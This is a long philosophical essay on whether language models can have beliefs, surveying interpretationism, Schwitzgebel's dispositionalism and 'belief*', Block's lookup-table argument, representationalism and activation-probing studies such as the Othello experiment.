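Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply the view to language models. Their interpretationist credits a system with beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well, whether or not the system is conscious. They discuss the idea that models, like photocopiers, pass on meanings that people have already given to words. Models sometimes make up a new name for a new thing, which is hard to explain as copying but easy to explain if the model intends to refer to that thing.

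Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find a stronger case in an experiment that placed language agents in a simulated town. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into its plans. Unless we attribute that goal to the agent, little connects its conversations.

As with Anna and her umbrella, an interpreter also has to say what the model wants. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman used this question as the title of a 2025 paper, *What Does ChatGPT Want?* Frankish (2024) writes in *What are large language models doing?* that if people produced such text, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative responses and believed that their words did so. On this reading, the assistant wants to help the nurse and believes that the pills are in the second drawer. But perhaps it only wants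 to write what a helpful assistant would write, and believes that such an assistant would write "the second drawer". Or perhaps it wants to continue the text in the most likely way.

The last suggestion, that the model wants to write the likeliest text, is the least useful. If "likeliest" means most like the training data, the suggestion makes false predictions, because fine-tuning leads models to refuse requests that many people online would answer. If it means likeliest according to the network's own probabilities, the desire fits whatever the model writes, so attributing it to the model predicts no more than attributing to the lectern a desire to stay put.

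The other two are harder to separate. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's apparent beliefs. If the assistant then names the wrong drawer, it may be writing what a villain would write, or it may still want to be helpful and be playing the villain because the user asked. Giving the right drawer as soon as the game ends would support the second reading. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them, and find the evidence inconclusive.

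### When two interpretations fit

The rival readings raise a general objection to the view that the best interpretation settles what a system believes, which is that two interpretations may be equally good. Davidson did not see this as a problem. He compared such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

Dennett thinks that the disagreement between interpreters could go deeper. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Each predicts her behaviour well, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can count it as one of the errors to be expected with any interpretation, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting her dinner order. Neither predicts better over the long run, and Dennett holds that no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella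 believed and wanted.

That is hard to accept about a person, but Dennett replies that such ties are rare in practice. Following John McCarthy, he compares interpreting behaviour to decoding a message. The longer the message, the less likely it is that two unrelated decodings will both make sense. Many bad interpretations also fail because their defenders have to invent ever stranger beliefs to save them. This defence works less well for language models. They produce plenty of text, but the interpretation that a model is helpful and the interpretation that it portrays a helpful character can agree on nearly all of it.

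### Does belief depend on an interpreter?

Another worry is that this view makes belief depend on interpreters, who themselves need beliefs in order to interpret. Dennett answers that we choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but our choice doesn't determine whether it would succeed. The pattern in behaviour is there even if nobody looks for it, so belief requires only that an interpretation would work.

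This answer fits poorly with some of his other remarks. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his sketch of an emerging consensus that, "strictly speaking", there are no such things as beliefs, though we cannot do without talk of them. He also treats both patterns in Ella's case as real but lets the observer choose, according to practical interests, which to call her beliefs.

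Millhouse (2021) proposes a more realist test, which measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short computer program can carry out the interpretation. A rock would presumably not count as a chess player, because a program that interpreted its states as moves would have to contain the whole game. This test makes the choice of interpretation less arbitrary, although two short programs might still give different interpretations.

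### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, keeps the interpretationist's criterion without treating it as a theory of belief. He stipulates that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system with the corresponding belief. The interpretation must make sense of the system's behaviour and help predict it in a wide range of cases. Quasi-desires work the same way. If the assistant quasi-believes that the pills are in the second drawer and quasi-wants to help, we can expect it to say where they are. The definition leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs, so even someone who thinks that no machine has ever believed anything can accept it. Chalmers can therefore ask which entity a user is talking to without first settling that dispute.

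Chalmers admits that it takes little to have quasi-beliefs. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some about the shape of a flat. Congdon objects that the term therefore does not capture what separates a modern language model from ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, and that it is of little use if one prompt can reverse a quasi-belief. Chalmers responds to worries about instability by arguing that a consistent core of behaviour is enough for many quasi-beliefs, even if a model has none on matters where it is inconsistent.

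In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita thinks that interpretationism misleads people by describing machines in words that belong to the psychology of living things. The prefix "quasi-" removes the implication that machines share that psychology, but DeVita finds the resulting explanations hollow and worries that they could miss rich internal states unlike anything in human psychology. That worry is a good reason to examine those states, and Chalmers's definition allows this.

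Congdon argues that we must eventually decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. According to Chalmers, most philosophers think that belief requires more than behaviour that can be interpreted in the right way. For Dennett there would be nothing left to decide, because a system whose behaviour can be interpreted that way already has beliefs.

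## Belief as dispositions to act, think and feel

Dennett's conditions for belief mention no feelings, but Schwitzgebel thinks that feelings are part of believing. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel roughly as people would expect of somebody who believes it. He calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief its dispositional stereotype. A human nurse who believes that the pills are in the second drawer has dispositions of three kinds:

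- **Behavioural:** the nurse will tell a colleague where the pills are, and will go to that drawer to fetch them.
- **Cognitive:** the nurse will draw conclusions, for example that the second drawer is not empty, and will form plans that fit them.
- **Phenomenal:** the nurse will have certain experiences, such as silently saying "second drawer" or feeling surprise if the drawer turns out to be empty.

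Some dispositions combine action and feeling, like the tendency to search anxiously if the pills are missing. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Even feeling sincere agreement is not enough, because people sometimes agree with sentences they don't understand.

How closely someone must match the stereotype depends on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has memorised for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but who isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We can say she believes it if we want to predict her score in a quiz on dates, but we would hesitate to say so if we wanted to know what she understands about European settlement.

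He compares beliefs to personality traits. Hot-tempered people react angrily to small provocations and take a long time to cool off. Something in their brains makes them like this, but a creature with a different brain and the same dispositions would be just as hot-tempered.

In his more recent paper, Schwitzgebel calls this kind of view superficialism. It holds that what a person believes depends entirely on surface facts, not on neurons or the deeper organisation of the mind. Behaviourists count only actual and possible outward behaviour as the surface. For them, a creature made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always behaved like somebody who believes this. Schwitzgebel's surface also includes experiences and cognitive dispositions, which need not be visible to other people.

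Schwitzgebel's account differs from functionalism because it leaves out a belief's causes. A functionalist defines Anna's belief that it will rain partly by its typical causes, such as dark clouds. For Schwitzgebel, whether Anna has this belief depends only on what she is now disposed to do, think and feel.

### Between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes Juliet, a philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and argues sincerely and forcefully that all races are equally intelligent. But when she looks round a new class, the black students never seem bright to her. She is more surprised by an insightful comment from a black student than from other students, and her bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

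Philosophers disagree about what Juliet believes. Aaron Zimmerman thinks she believes the races are equal and that something less than belief produces her other reactions. Tamar Gendler agrees, and calls these automatic, habitual responses "aliefs". David Hunter thinks Juliet believes the races are unequal and wishes she didn't. Darrell Rowbottom thinks she switches between the two beliefs.

Schwitzgebel asks what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race, a question Rowbottom's answer leaves open. He objects that Gendler and Hunter each favour one half of Juliet's dispositions over the other, when reasoning and habit are too entangled to separate this way. His own view is that Juliet is in between believing and not believing. Similarly, a woman who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life is neither simply honest nor simply dishonest, and there is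 nothing more to find out about her honesty once we have said where she lies and where she doesn't.

Being in between believing and not believing is different from being unsure. Juliet is in between, but she would bet heavily on equality. People can still give a plain answer about whether she believes in equality when the context calls for one. Someone predicting what she will say in a debate can say that she does, and two black students she has treated unfairly can say that she doesn't.

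Juliet seems to know that the races are equally intelligent, and many philosophers think that nobody can know something without believing it. To keep this view of belief, Schwitzgebel gives up that principle. He suggests that knowing may be more like having a capacity, and believing more like having a tendency.

He defends this way of talking on practical grounds. If we treat whatever we sincerely affirm as what we believe, we get a flattering picture of ourselves. He says he values his family above his work, for example, yet he leaves early for the office, comes home late and lets his mind wander to philosophy on family holidays. This is a reason to use the word "believe" in his way. He does not claim that it shows what belief really is, because he doubts there is any such fact.

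### Why stop at the surface?

Schwitzgebel begins his defence of superficialism with intuitions about cases. Suppose an alien sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet, recoils in horror, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Even if its mind works as differently from ours as possible, most people would say it finds the dungarees hideous. Now suppose a creature's mind is built just like ours, but it has no tendency to avoid plaid dungarees or to think badly of them. It seems wrong to say this creature finds them hideous.

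Schwitzgebel's pragmatic defence starts from why we care what people believe. If we want to buy a friend a birthday present, we want to know what would delight her, not how her mind stores information. He imagines that we had a separate word, "schmelief", for the equivalent state in people whose dispositions match ours but whose minds have a different deep structure. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. We would soon want a third word for what they have in common, which Schwitzgebel calls "lululieving". This word would be more useful than the other two, and the only one we could apply to a new acquaintance whose inner structure we didn't know. He concludes that lululieving is what we meant by "believing" all along, or should have meant.

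The argument gives a good reason to have a word for the shared pattern, but a critic can deny that "belief" is that word, just as the doctors in Putnam's example denied that "polio" meant a set of symptoms.

Schwitzgebel also offers a scientific defence that bears on this reply. He argues that research on the structures behind human belief covers only humans, or perhaps mammals. A theory of belief in general should also apply to aliens and machines, so it shouldn't depend too closely on how human minds happen to work. This is a good reason not to require that believers have human brains, but it leaves open whether they must all share some more abstract inner structure.

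### What experience adds, and what it costs

This account avoids Strawson's charge of denying experience. Schwitzgebel says that believing includes a disposition to *feel* surprise, but he does not say that the feeling is itself a disposition or try to reduce it to anything else. He can also count the weather watchers as believers, because their inability to move excuses their inaction.

The drawback is that if the nurse's assistant program feels nothing, it can match only part of the stereotype and is at best an in-between believer.

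Schwitzgebel imagines people who behave as if plaid dungarees were hideous but who, on seeing them, feel delight or have only the experience of hearing a trumpet. We would hesitate to say that these people find the dungarees hideous. But they have experiences that don't fit their behavior, while a machine without consciousness has no experiences, and Schwitzgebel admits that intuitions about zombies probably differ. So his examples are better evidence that contrary feelings count against a belief than that a believer must feel something.

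Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call accounts that include dispositions to have experiences "wide dispositionalism" and accounts that leave out experience "narrow dispositionalism". Robert Stalnaker's narrow account defines belief and desire together. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. For example, Anna's habit of taking an umbrella fits a belief that it is raining and a desire to stay dry, because an umbrella would keep her dry if it were raining.

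If narrow dispositionalism is right, consciousness is no obstacle to machine belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that every viable version allows language agents to have beliefs, and that some versions allow much simpler learning programs to have them too. They also doubt that belief requires experience. They argue that if advanced aliens visited us, we could know that the aliens had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could reply that we would know only that the aliens were at least in-between believers. But the example still challenges his view, since few people would feel they had to settle whether the aliens were conscious before asking what they believed about us.

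Narrow accounts like Stalnaker's, however, still have no answer to the weather watchers.

### Belief* and the robot at the wrong drawer

Schwitzgebel expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether machines are conscious. In the meantime, people will need some way of saying what a machine takes to be true, and he offers the term "belief*" for this purpose. A system has a belief* if it has the right behavioural dispositions, along with cognitive dispositions that we can define in terms of behaviour. He suggests that a language model believes* a proposition P if it meets roughly these conditions:

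1. It consistently outputs P, or something equivalent, when somebody asks about P directly.
2. It often outputs P when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies P, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from it.
4. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply some further claim that matters to what it is writing, it commonly outputs that claim or enters a state that makes it easier to do so later.
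5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence against P.

The conditions are deliberately vague, as they would be for a personality trait. The chatbots Schwitzgebel tried in March 2025 were too inconsistent on many topics to meet them.

A robot that moves around the ward gives us more evidence about whether it has beliefs. Schwitzgebel adapts a test that psychologists use with young children. In a common version, a doll puts a toy in one place, somebody moves it while the doll is away, and the child has to say where the doll will look. In Schwitzgebel's version, the robot takes the doll's place. It left the pills in the second drawer yesterday, and somebody has since moved them. At pill time it rolls to the second drawer, and it tells anyone who asks that the pills are there. When it finds the drawer empty, it asks whether somebody has moved them and starts to search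 or calls for help, or at least doesn't act as if it had pills to give the patient.

The robot meets the conditions for a false belief* because its answers and movements agree, it draws the obvious conclusion that it can fetch the pills from that drawer, and it changes course when the evidence changes. A robot that had to search the whole room from the start would lack the belief*. Nurses would find the difference useful whether or not either robot feels anything.

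The asterisk is hard to pronounce, so Schwitzgebel predicts that people will drop it. They will say that the robot "believes" the pills are in the drawer, at first loosely and eventually literally. He expects that people who care about machine consciousness will keep arguing about it in other terms, and that the question of whether robots *really* believe will come to seem "a philosopher's quibble".

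This prediction is about the word "believe", so if its meaning changes, someone who says in the future that the robot believes and someone who denies it today could both be right. But the argument from schmelief makes the prediction awkward for Schwitzgebel. A nurse and a robot that both keep track of the pills have something important in common, and by his own reasoning the word for what they share should prevail over a word that applies only to the nurse. He can resist this conclusion only by insisting that we care about believers' inner lives as well as their behaviour. He does say so, but also concedes that we often care much more about behaviour and that insisting on consciousness may soon look old-fashioned.

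### Posłajko's unreal beliefs

Krzysztof Posłajko agrees that we attribute beliefs on the basis of surface dispositions, but argues in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism* that ordinary people then mistakenly assume that an inner state stored in the believer's mind causes the behaviour. Posłajko sees no good evidence for inner states that match the beliefs we attribute. On this view, beliefs exist, and it can be true that Anna believes it will rain. But beliefs are not fully real, because they do not form a natural kind, a category whose members share many features beyond the one that defines it.

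Posłajko compares believers to heads of state. There are many heads of state, and diplomats find the term useful, but no interesting generalisations apply to them. People who believe that the sea is cold are a similarly mixed group. Some stay on the beach, and others plunge in because they like cold water or want to show fortitude. They may have little in common beyond a readiness to say that the sea is cold.

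Schwitzgebel answers that ordinary thinking about belief is less uniform than this. People sometimes talk as if beliefs were stored causes and sometimes as if they were patterns, and philosophers can make the notion precise either way. He also regards everyday categories as real enough, even if no science uses them. So far, the two disagree mainly about how much it takes for something to count as real.

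Posłajko's proposal and the conditions for belief* differ more sharply about robots. Posłajko imagines a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner that can answer questions, argue for its answers and use them to pursue goals that somebody else has set. Posłajko thinks that if it has no motives or plans of its own, its dispositions may be too limited for it to count as a genuine believer. The conditions for belief* don't require such motives or plans. Beliefs need desires to guide action, but assigned goals can fill that role, so requiring independent motives needs a further argument. Posłajko presents the proposal as preliminary.

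### Do beliefs have stereotypes at all?

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, think it is a mistake to compare beliefs to personality traits. Greed inclines a person to behave in certain ways, but they argue that a belief does not incline anyone to do anything until it combines with other mental states. For example, most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates knew what was in his cup and drank it.

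Moore and Botterill admit that some beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining, have typical effects. The effects of other beliefs vary enormously. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may get up to catch a train or stay in bed. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena makes hardly any difference to what most people do. They compare defining beliefs by such effects to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by different means of transport.

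Schwitzgebel had already conceded to Chisholm that beliefs guide action only together with other mental states. He accepts this because, like Ryle on Tanney's reading, he isn't trying to translate mental words into other words. He also allows stereotypes to include unusual circumstances. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous might wear them to put off an unwanted suitor, and Schwitzgebel counts the disposition to do so as part of the belief. The stereotype for believing that a cup contains hemlock could include drinking from it if one has resolved to die. A person who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena would also be surprised to read that he died in Paris.

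This reply deals with the counterexamples, but it raises the question of how people know which dispositions belong on such an endless list. They seem to work it out from the belief's content and what the believer wants. Moore and Botterill have a simple explanation. They think a belief *is* information, which people use however suits their purposes, and that the dispositions are effects of having it.

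They therefore think that dispositions are evidence of belief and that the belief itself helps to cause them. If believing that it will rain just is being disposed to take an umbrella and so on, it can seem empty to say that Anna took her umbrella because she believed it would rain. Schwitzgebel answers, much as Ryle did, that we also say a glass broke because it was fragile. That explanation is informative because it implies that a tougher glass might have survived the same knock. Mentioning Anna's belief likewise tells us that she didn't take the umbrella for shade and that she will probably bring in the washing. Posłajko still thinks it simpler to suppose that "because" introduces a cause here, as it usually does elsewhere. Even a good dispositional explanation leaves open why Anna has this whole set of dispositions.

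In-between cases raise the same question. Moore and Botterill consider someone who can no longer recall that an old friend was called Konstantin but could pick the name from a list. They also discuss Schwitzgebel's example of Ben, who reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed and drives towards it the next morning anyway. Schwitzgebel places both people between believing and not believing. Using Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's distinction between storage and access, Moore and Botterill suggest that the friend's name is still in memory but hard to reach, and that an old belief or a habit guided Ben's driving before the news about the bridge could affect it.

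Schwitzgebel can describe these differences too, and he lists partial forgetting as a pattern of its own. But describing the pattern does not explain why a prompt brings the name back. In that early paper he left such explanations to theories of inner representation, which he wanted to supplement rather than replace. He has since become more critical of these theories, and in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* he objects that their proponents mistake "a cartoon sketch of the mind" for the real thing.

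## Belief as a stored inner representation

Schwitzgebel thinks that whether someone has a belief depends on surface facts, regardless of how the mind works underneath. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine to show that the same approach fails for intelligence. He defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

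### The lookup-table machine

Block starts by giving his behaviourist opponents the best definition he can find, which treats conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. The usual objections to behaviourism don't refute this definition. Someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still has the capacity. A person can fake pain, but it is hard to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent.

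Block's machine does this. Suppose a test lasts an hour and the interrogator and the machine take turns typing a sentence. There is a limit to how much anyone can type in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A vast team of programmers writes down every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine has a sensible answer to everything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of any clever pun it makes.

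A two-way radio also produces sensible replies, but only because a person at the other end hears the questions. Nobody hears the questions put to Block's machine, so the capacity to answer them belongs to the machine itself.

One objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since people normally judge intelligence by what others say and do. He answers with the story of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. When we find out how Jones does it, we stop thinking of him as a genius without changing what we mean by the word. Block also doesn't require intelligent beings to think as humans do. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour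 involves no intelligence.

The machine is a problem for anyone who judges minds by behaviour alone. Someone taking the intentional stance would predict its replies very well, and in theory it could meet Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*. Dennett suggested adding a requirement that the resources an intelligent system needs must not grow exponentially with the length of its task. Block replies that this is a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism.

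### How big the table would be

Block's admittedly arbitrary estimate is that English has 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which allows (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Even six sentences allow 10⁹⁰, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The programmers can save space by storing only one reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's sentences multiply the possibilities. Three exchanges then require 10⁴⁵ entries, but six require 10⁹⁰. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the interrogator longer remarks and arrives at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries for an hour.

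Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, turns the question round and calculates how long a conversation a machine of a given size could survive. If speech carries β bits of information per second, a conversation of *t* seconds can go in about 2^(βt) different ways. A store of *N* bits with at least one bit for each of them therefore lasts at most

*t* = log₂(*N*) / β

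seconds. Shieber assumes 200 words a minute and five bits a word, so β is about 16.7. He then supposes that the store fills the universe and holds one bit in every Planck volume, a unit vastly smaller than an atom. That makes log₂(*N*) about 610, and the machine runs out of replies after 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add only about half a second. The limit falls to 27 seconds if we allow for the time that signals take to cross the store. With a radius of one mile and a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the machine lasts about six seconds.

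Block had already answered that his machine only needs to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence *is*. That is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to converse, but not to someone who, like Turing, offers conversation as a test. No actual machine could talk sensibly for ten minutes using Block's table, and Shieber (2006) argues that passing can still count as statistical proof of intelligence, though not logical proof.

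McDermott questions whether the machine would be unintelligent. If scientists had written a program that modelled a person's mind, an automatic procedure could work out all its replies in advance and store them in a table, without programmers inventing any conversations. The table would then be an optimised version of an intelligent program, and McDermott thinks we should grant it whatever mental states we grant to the original. This weakens the argument that the cleverness must belong to the programmers. But his argument assumes that optimising a program preserves its mental states, which Block would deny. A printed multiplication table, for example, gives the same answers as a person who multiplies, but it doesn't multiply.

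The size of the table also shows that a language model is not a machine of this kind. The model can sustain a conversation for far longer than 27 seconds, so it must be working out at least some of its replies. Block admits he can't say much about what his machine lacks beyond a certain "richness" in its processing, whereas representationalists are more specific about what a believer needs.

### Sentences in the head

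Fodor developed the best-known version of representationalism. Ludwig's lecture slides, *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, summarise it in three claims. People think in an inner system of representations that has a grammar, as a language does. To believe or want something is to stand in a computational relation to a sentence of that system. Beliefs are separate stored items that cause people to think and act as they do.

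On this view, a nurse who believes the pills are in the second drawer has an inner sentence with that content and uses it as a premise in reasoning. A patient who only hopes the pills are there has a sentence with the same content but uses it differently. Philosophers often say that the nurse's sentence is in a "belief box" and the patient's is in a "hope box". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, dislike the metaphor because it suggests that all beliefs sit in one place. They say the boxes were only meant to stand for different relations to a representation.

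The theory explains several facts about thought that dispositionalists mostly take for granted. Anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can usually also think that the mouse sees the tiger, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. The theory also explains how a nurse can believe that the pills are in the drawer without believing that the warfarin is, even though the pills are warfarin. The nurse has two representations of the same drug and may not know that they match. A dispositionalist can say that the nurse would answer yes if asked whether the pills are in the drawer and no if asked whether the warfarin is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that this difference in dispositions results from what the nurse believes and does not explain it.

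### Evidence from psychology

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think that psychologists have found laws about belief that no account of its surface can explain. Their simplest example comes from a 1956 study of card sorting. People told to pick out the spades and clubs from a pack work faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the cards are the same. Representationalists explain this by saying that the second group represents the task with two negations, and so needs extra steps to get from "this is a spade" to "this is not a diamond and not a heart". A dispositionalist can say that believing one has the second task includes being disposed to sort slowly, but that doesn't explain why people who believe this sort slowly.

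Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith's 1959 experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict, produced a more surprising result. Participants spent a long time turning knobs for no purpose. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that the task was fun. Afterwards, the people paid $1 said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did, although one would expect a larger reward to make a task more attractive. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the result as self-justification. Twenty dollars was a good reason to tell a small lie in 1959, but people who had lied for a dollar faced the unpleasant thought that they had deceived somebody for almost nothing, and escaped it by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

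In another experiment, people rank items such as record albums and then choose between two they ranked about equally. When they rank the items again, the chosen one tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. The effect is stronger in people with amnesia who can't form new explicit memories, which suggests that the process is unconscious. This is weaker evidence than the knob-turning experiment. First rankings are imprecise, so the choice may reveal a slight preference that people already had, and the second ranking would then shift even if no attitude had changed.

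Other experiments concern the parts of thoughts and the way people draw inferences. People who have just read "doctor" recognise "nurse" as a word faster than "tree", which suggests that the mind links its stored representations of related things. In one study, people read the sentence "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then saw a 3 flash up too briefly to notice. They then responded faster to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not speed up their response to a 3. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind automatically applies a rule of inference to the form of its representations.

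They use storage to explain why Juliet's reactions to her students don't match her sincere views on race. On their view, the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments that can contradict one another. Juliet's egalitarian belief guides what she says, and a racist belief in another fragment guides her quick reactions. David Lewis gave a more innocent example from his own life. He believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He had apparently never put the three beliefs together.

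These findings are good evidence that the human mind uses structured representations, and that dispositions alone do not explain why people think as they do. They are less decisive about what belief is. Schwitzgebel can accept that inner representations cause Juliet's reactions and still say that having the belief consists in the pattern of those reactions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that we should identify beliefs with whatever explains the laws about them, as science does with its other subjects. This is reasonable if "belief" is a scientific term. Schwitzgebel thinks it is an everyday term we use to predict how people will act and feel, and no experiment on memory can settle that disagreement. His point that such research covers only human minds also applies here.

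### How many beliefs about the planets?

Schwitzgebel objects that the storage picture raises questions that seem to have no answers. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum quote his example of someone who believes that there are eight planets. Does this person also believe that there are fewer than nine, that there are fewer than 127, or that Shakespeare probably underestimated the number? A dispositionalist can say yes to each to the extent that the person is ready to act, think and feel accordingly, but a representationalist has to say which of these claims the person has stored and which the person would only work out if asked.

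Schwitzgebel also asks which representation causes a given action. When a nurse goes to fetch the pills, the relevant sentence might be "The pills are in the second drawer", "The pills are in the drawer below the top one" or "The warfarin is where I left it". He thinks finding the one true answer is a pseudo-problem that arises only because representationalists commit themselves to too much detail about how the mind is built.

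Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that these are ordinary empirical questions. Inferring something normally takes longer than retrieving it, so someone who has stored "There are eight planets" should agree to that faster than to "There are fewer than 127 planets". But they admit that speed is not a reliable guide, because remembering an old password can take longer than realising, for the first time, that there have been fewer presidents called Bush than there are atoms in the universe. Reaction times therefore can't be used to list what somebody has stored. A representationalist can still maintain that people store beliefs without being able to list them all. Schwitzgebel's objection is stronger against anyone who expects each belief that people attribute to correspond to one stored sentence.

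### Reading a network's activations

Researchers can record every number in a language model's network and change any of them, whereas they can't search a person's memory for a stored sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this access makes up for the disadvantages of interpreting a machine. One disadvantage is that offering bets, which can reveal what people believe, may not work on a model, because it can't collect its winnings and may not care about money.

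The commonest tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads information from the network's activations. To build one that detects truth, researchers would:

1. Collect sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
2. Feed each sentence to the language model and record the activations at a chosen layer, usually for the last token. These form a long list of numbers, **x**.
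3. Train the probe to tell the true sentences from the false ones using only these numbers. A simple probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and answers "true" if **w**·**x** + *b* is greater than zero.
4. Try the probe on sentences that it has not met before.

If each **x** had only two numbers, we could plot the sentences as dots on paper. For a good probe, **w** would give a direction along which the true sentences lie at one end and the false ones at the other. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the idea is the same.

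A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups, but that information may not be about truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did very well on their own collection of sentences, which contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein then added negated sentences like "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly chance, even after some training on other negated sentences, so they had not detected truth in general.

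Even a probe that works on every sentence would not show that the model *uses* the information. Suppose a ward robot's camera records the colour of each drawer, but nothing in its program depends on colour. An engineer could read the colours from the camera's data, but erasing them would not change the robot's behaviour. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes in the right way.

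### The Othello network

A 2023 experiment combined both methods. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The model received only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no information about the rules or the existence of a board. It learned to give high probabilities to legal moves, although there are far too many possible games to memorise.

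Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, or about one square per board. The researchers then altered the activations to change the colour of the disc represented on a particular square. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could reach that board. So the model was using its representation of the board to choose moves, and had not just memorised which moves tend to follow one another.

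This is what a representationalist would look for, at least for one small subject. If the network had relied on a lookup table of move lists, it would have had no internal representation of the board to change. But the network dealt only with Othello. A model that answers a nurse's questions has to handle pills, rotas and much else, and it is harder to say what its representation of a fact would look like. Researchers have therefore searched for a general marker of truth, which a model could attach to any sentence and use when generating text.

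### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that such a marker should meet. All four come in degrees.

- **Accuracy:** the representation should mostly get things right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise true beliefs can't help to explain why the model performs so well.
- **Coherence:** it should treat "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as opposites, give the same verdict when somebody rewords a sentence, and also work for combinations of sentences.
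- **Uniformity:** the same method should read it whether the subject is cities, numbers or plants.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it, together with other information, to decide what to write.

None of the first three is enough to identify belief. In nearly any set of statements whose truth is settled, the true ones are also the ones most Westerners accept, so an accurate probe could be detecting either truth or acceptance. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers, since the number of stars in the Milky Way, for example, must be even or odd even though nobody knows which. They can also measure coherence from a model's outputs alone. But what most Westerners accept is fairly coherent too, so testing for coherence may not distinguish truth from acceptance.

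The use condition links the representation to the role of belief by requiring that it affect the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If we shift its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should start to recommend the newspaper. In the pills example, a similar change to "The pills are in the second drawer" should affect where the model sends the nurse and its answer on whether the drawer needs locking.

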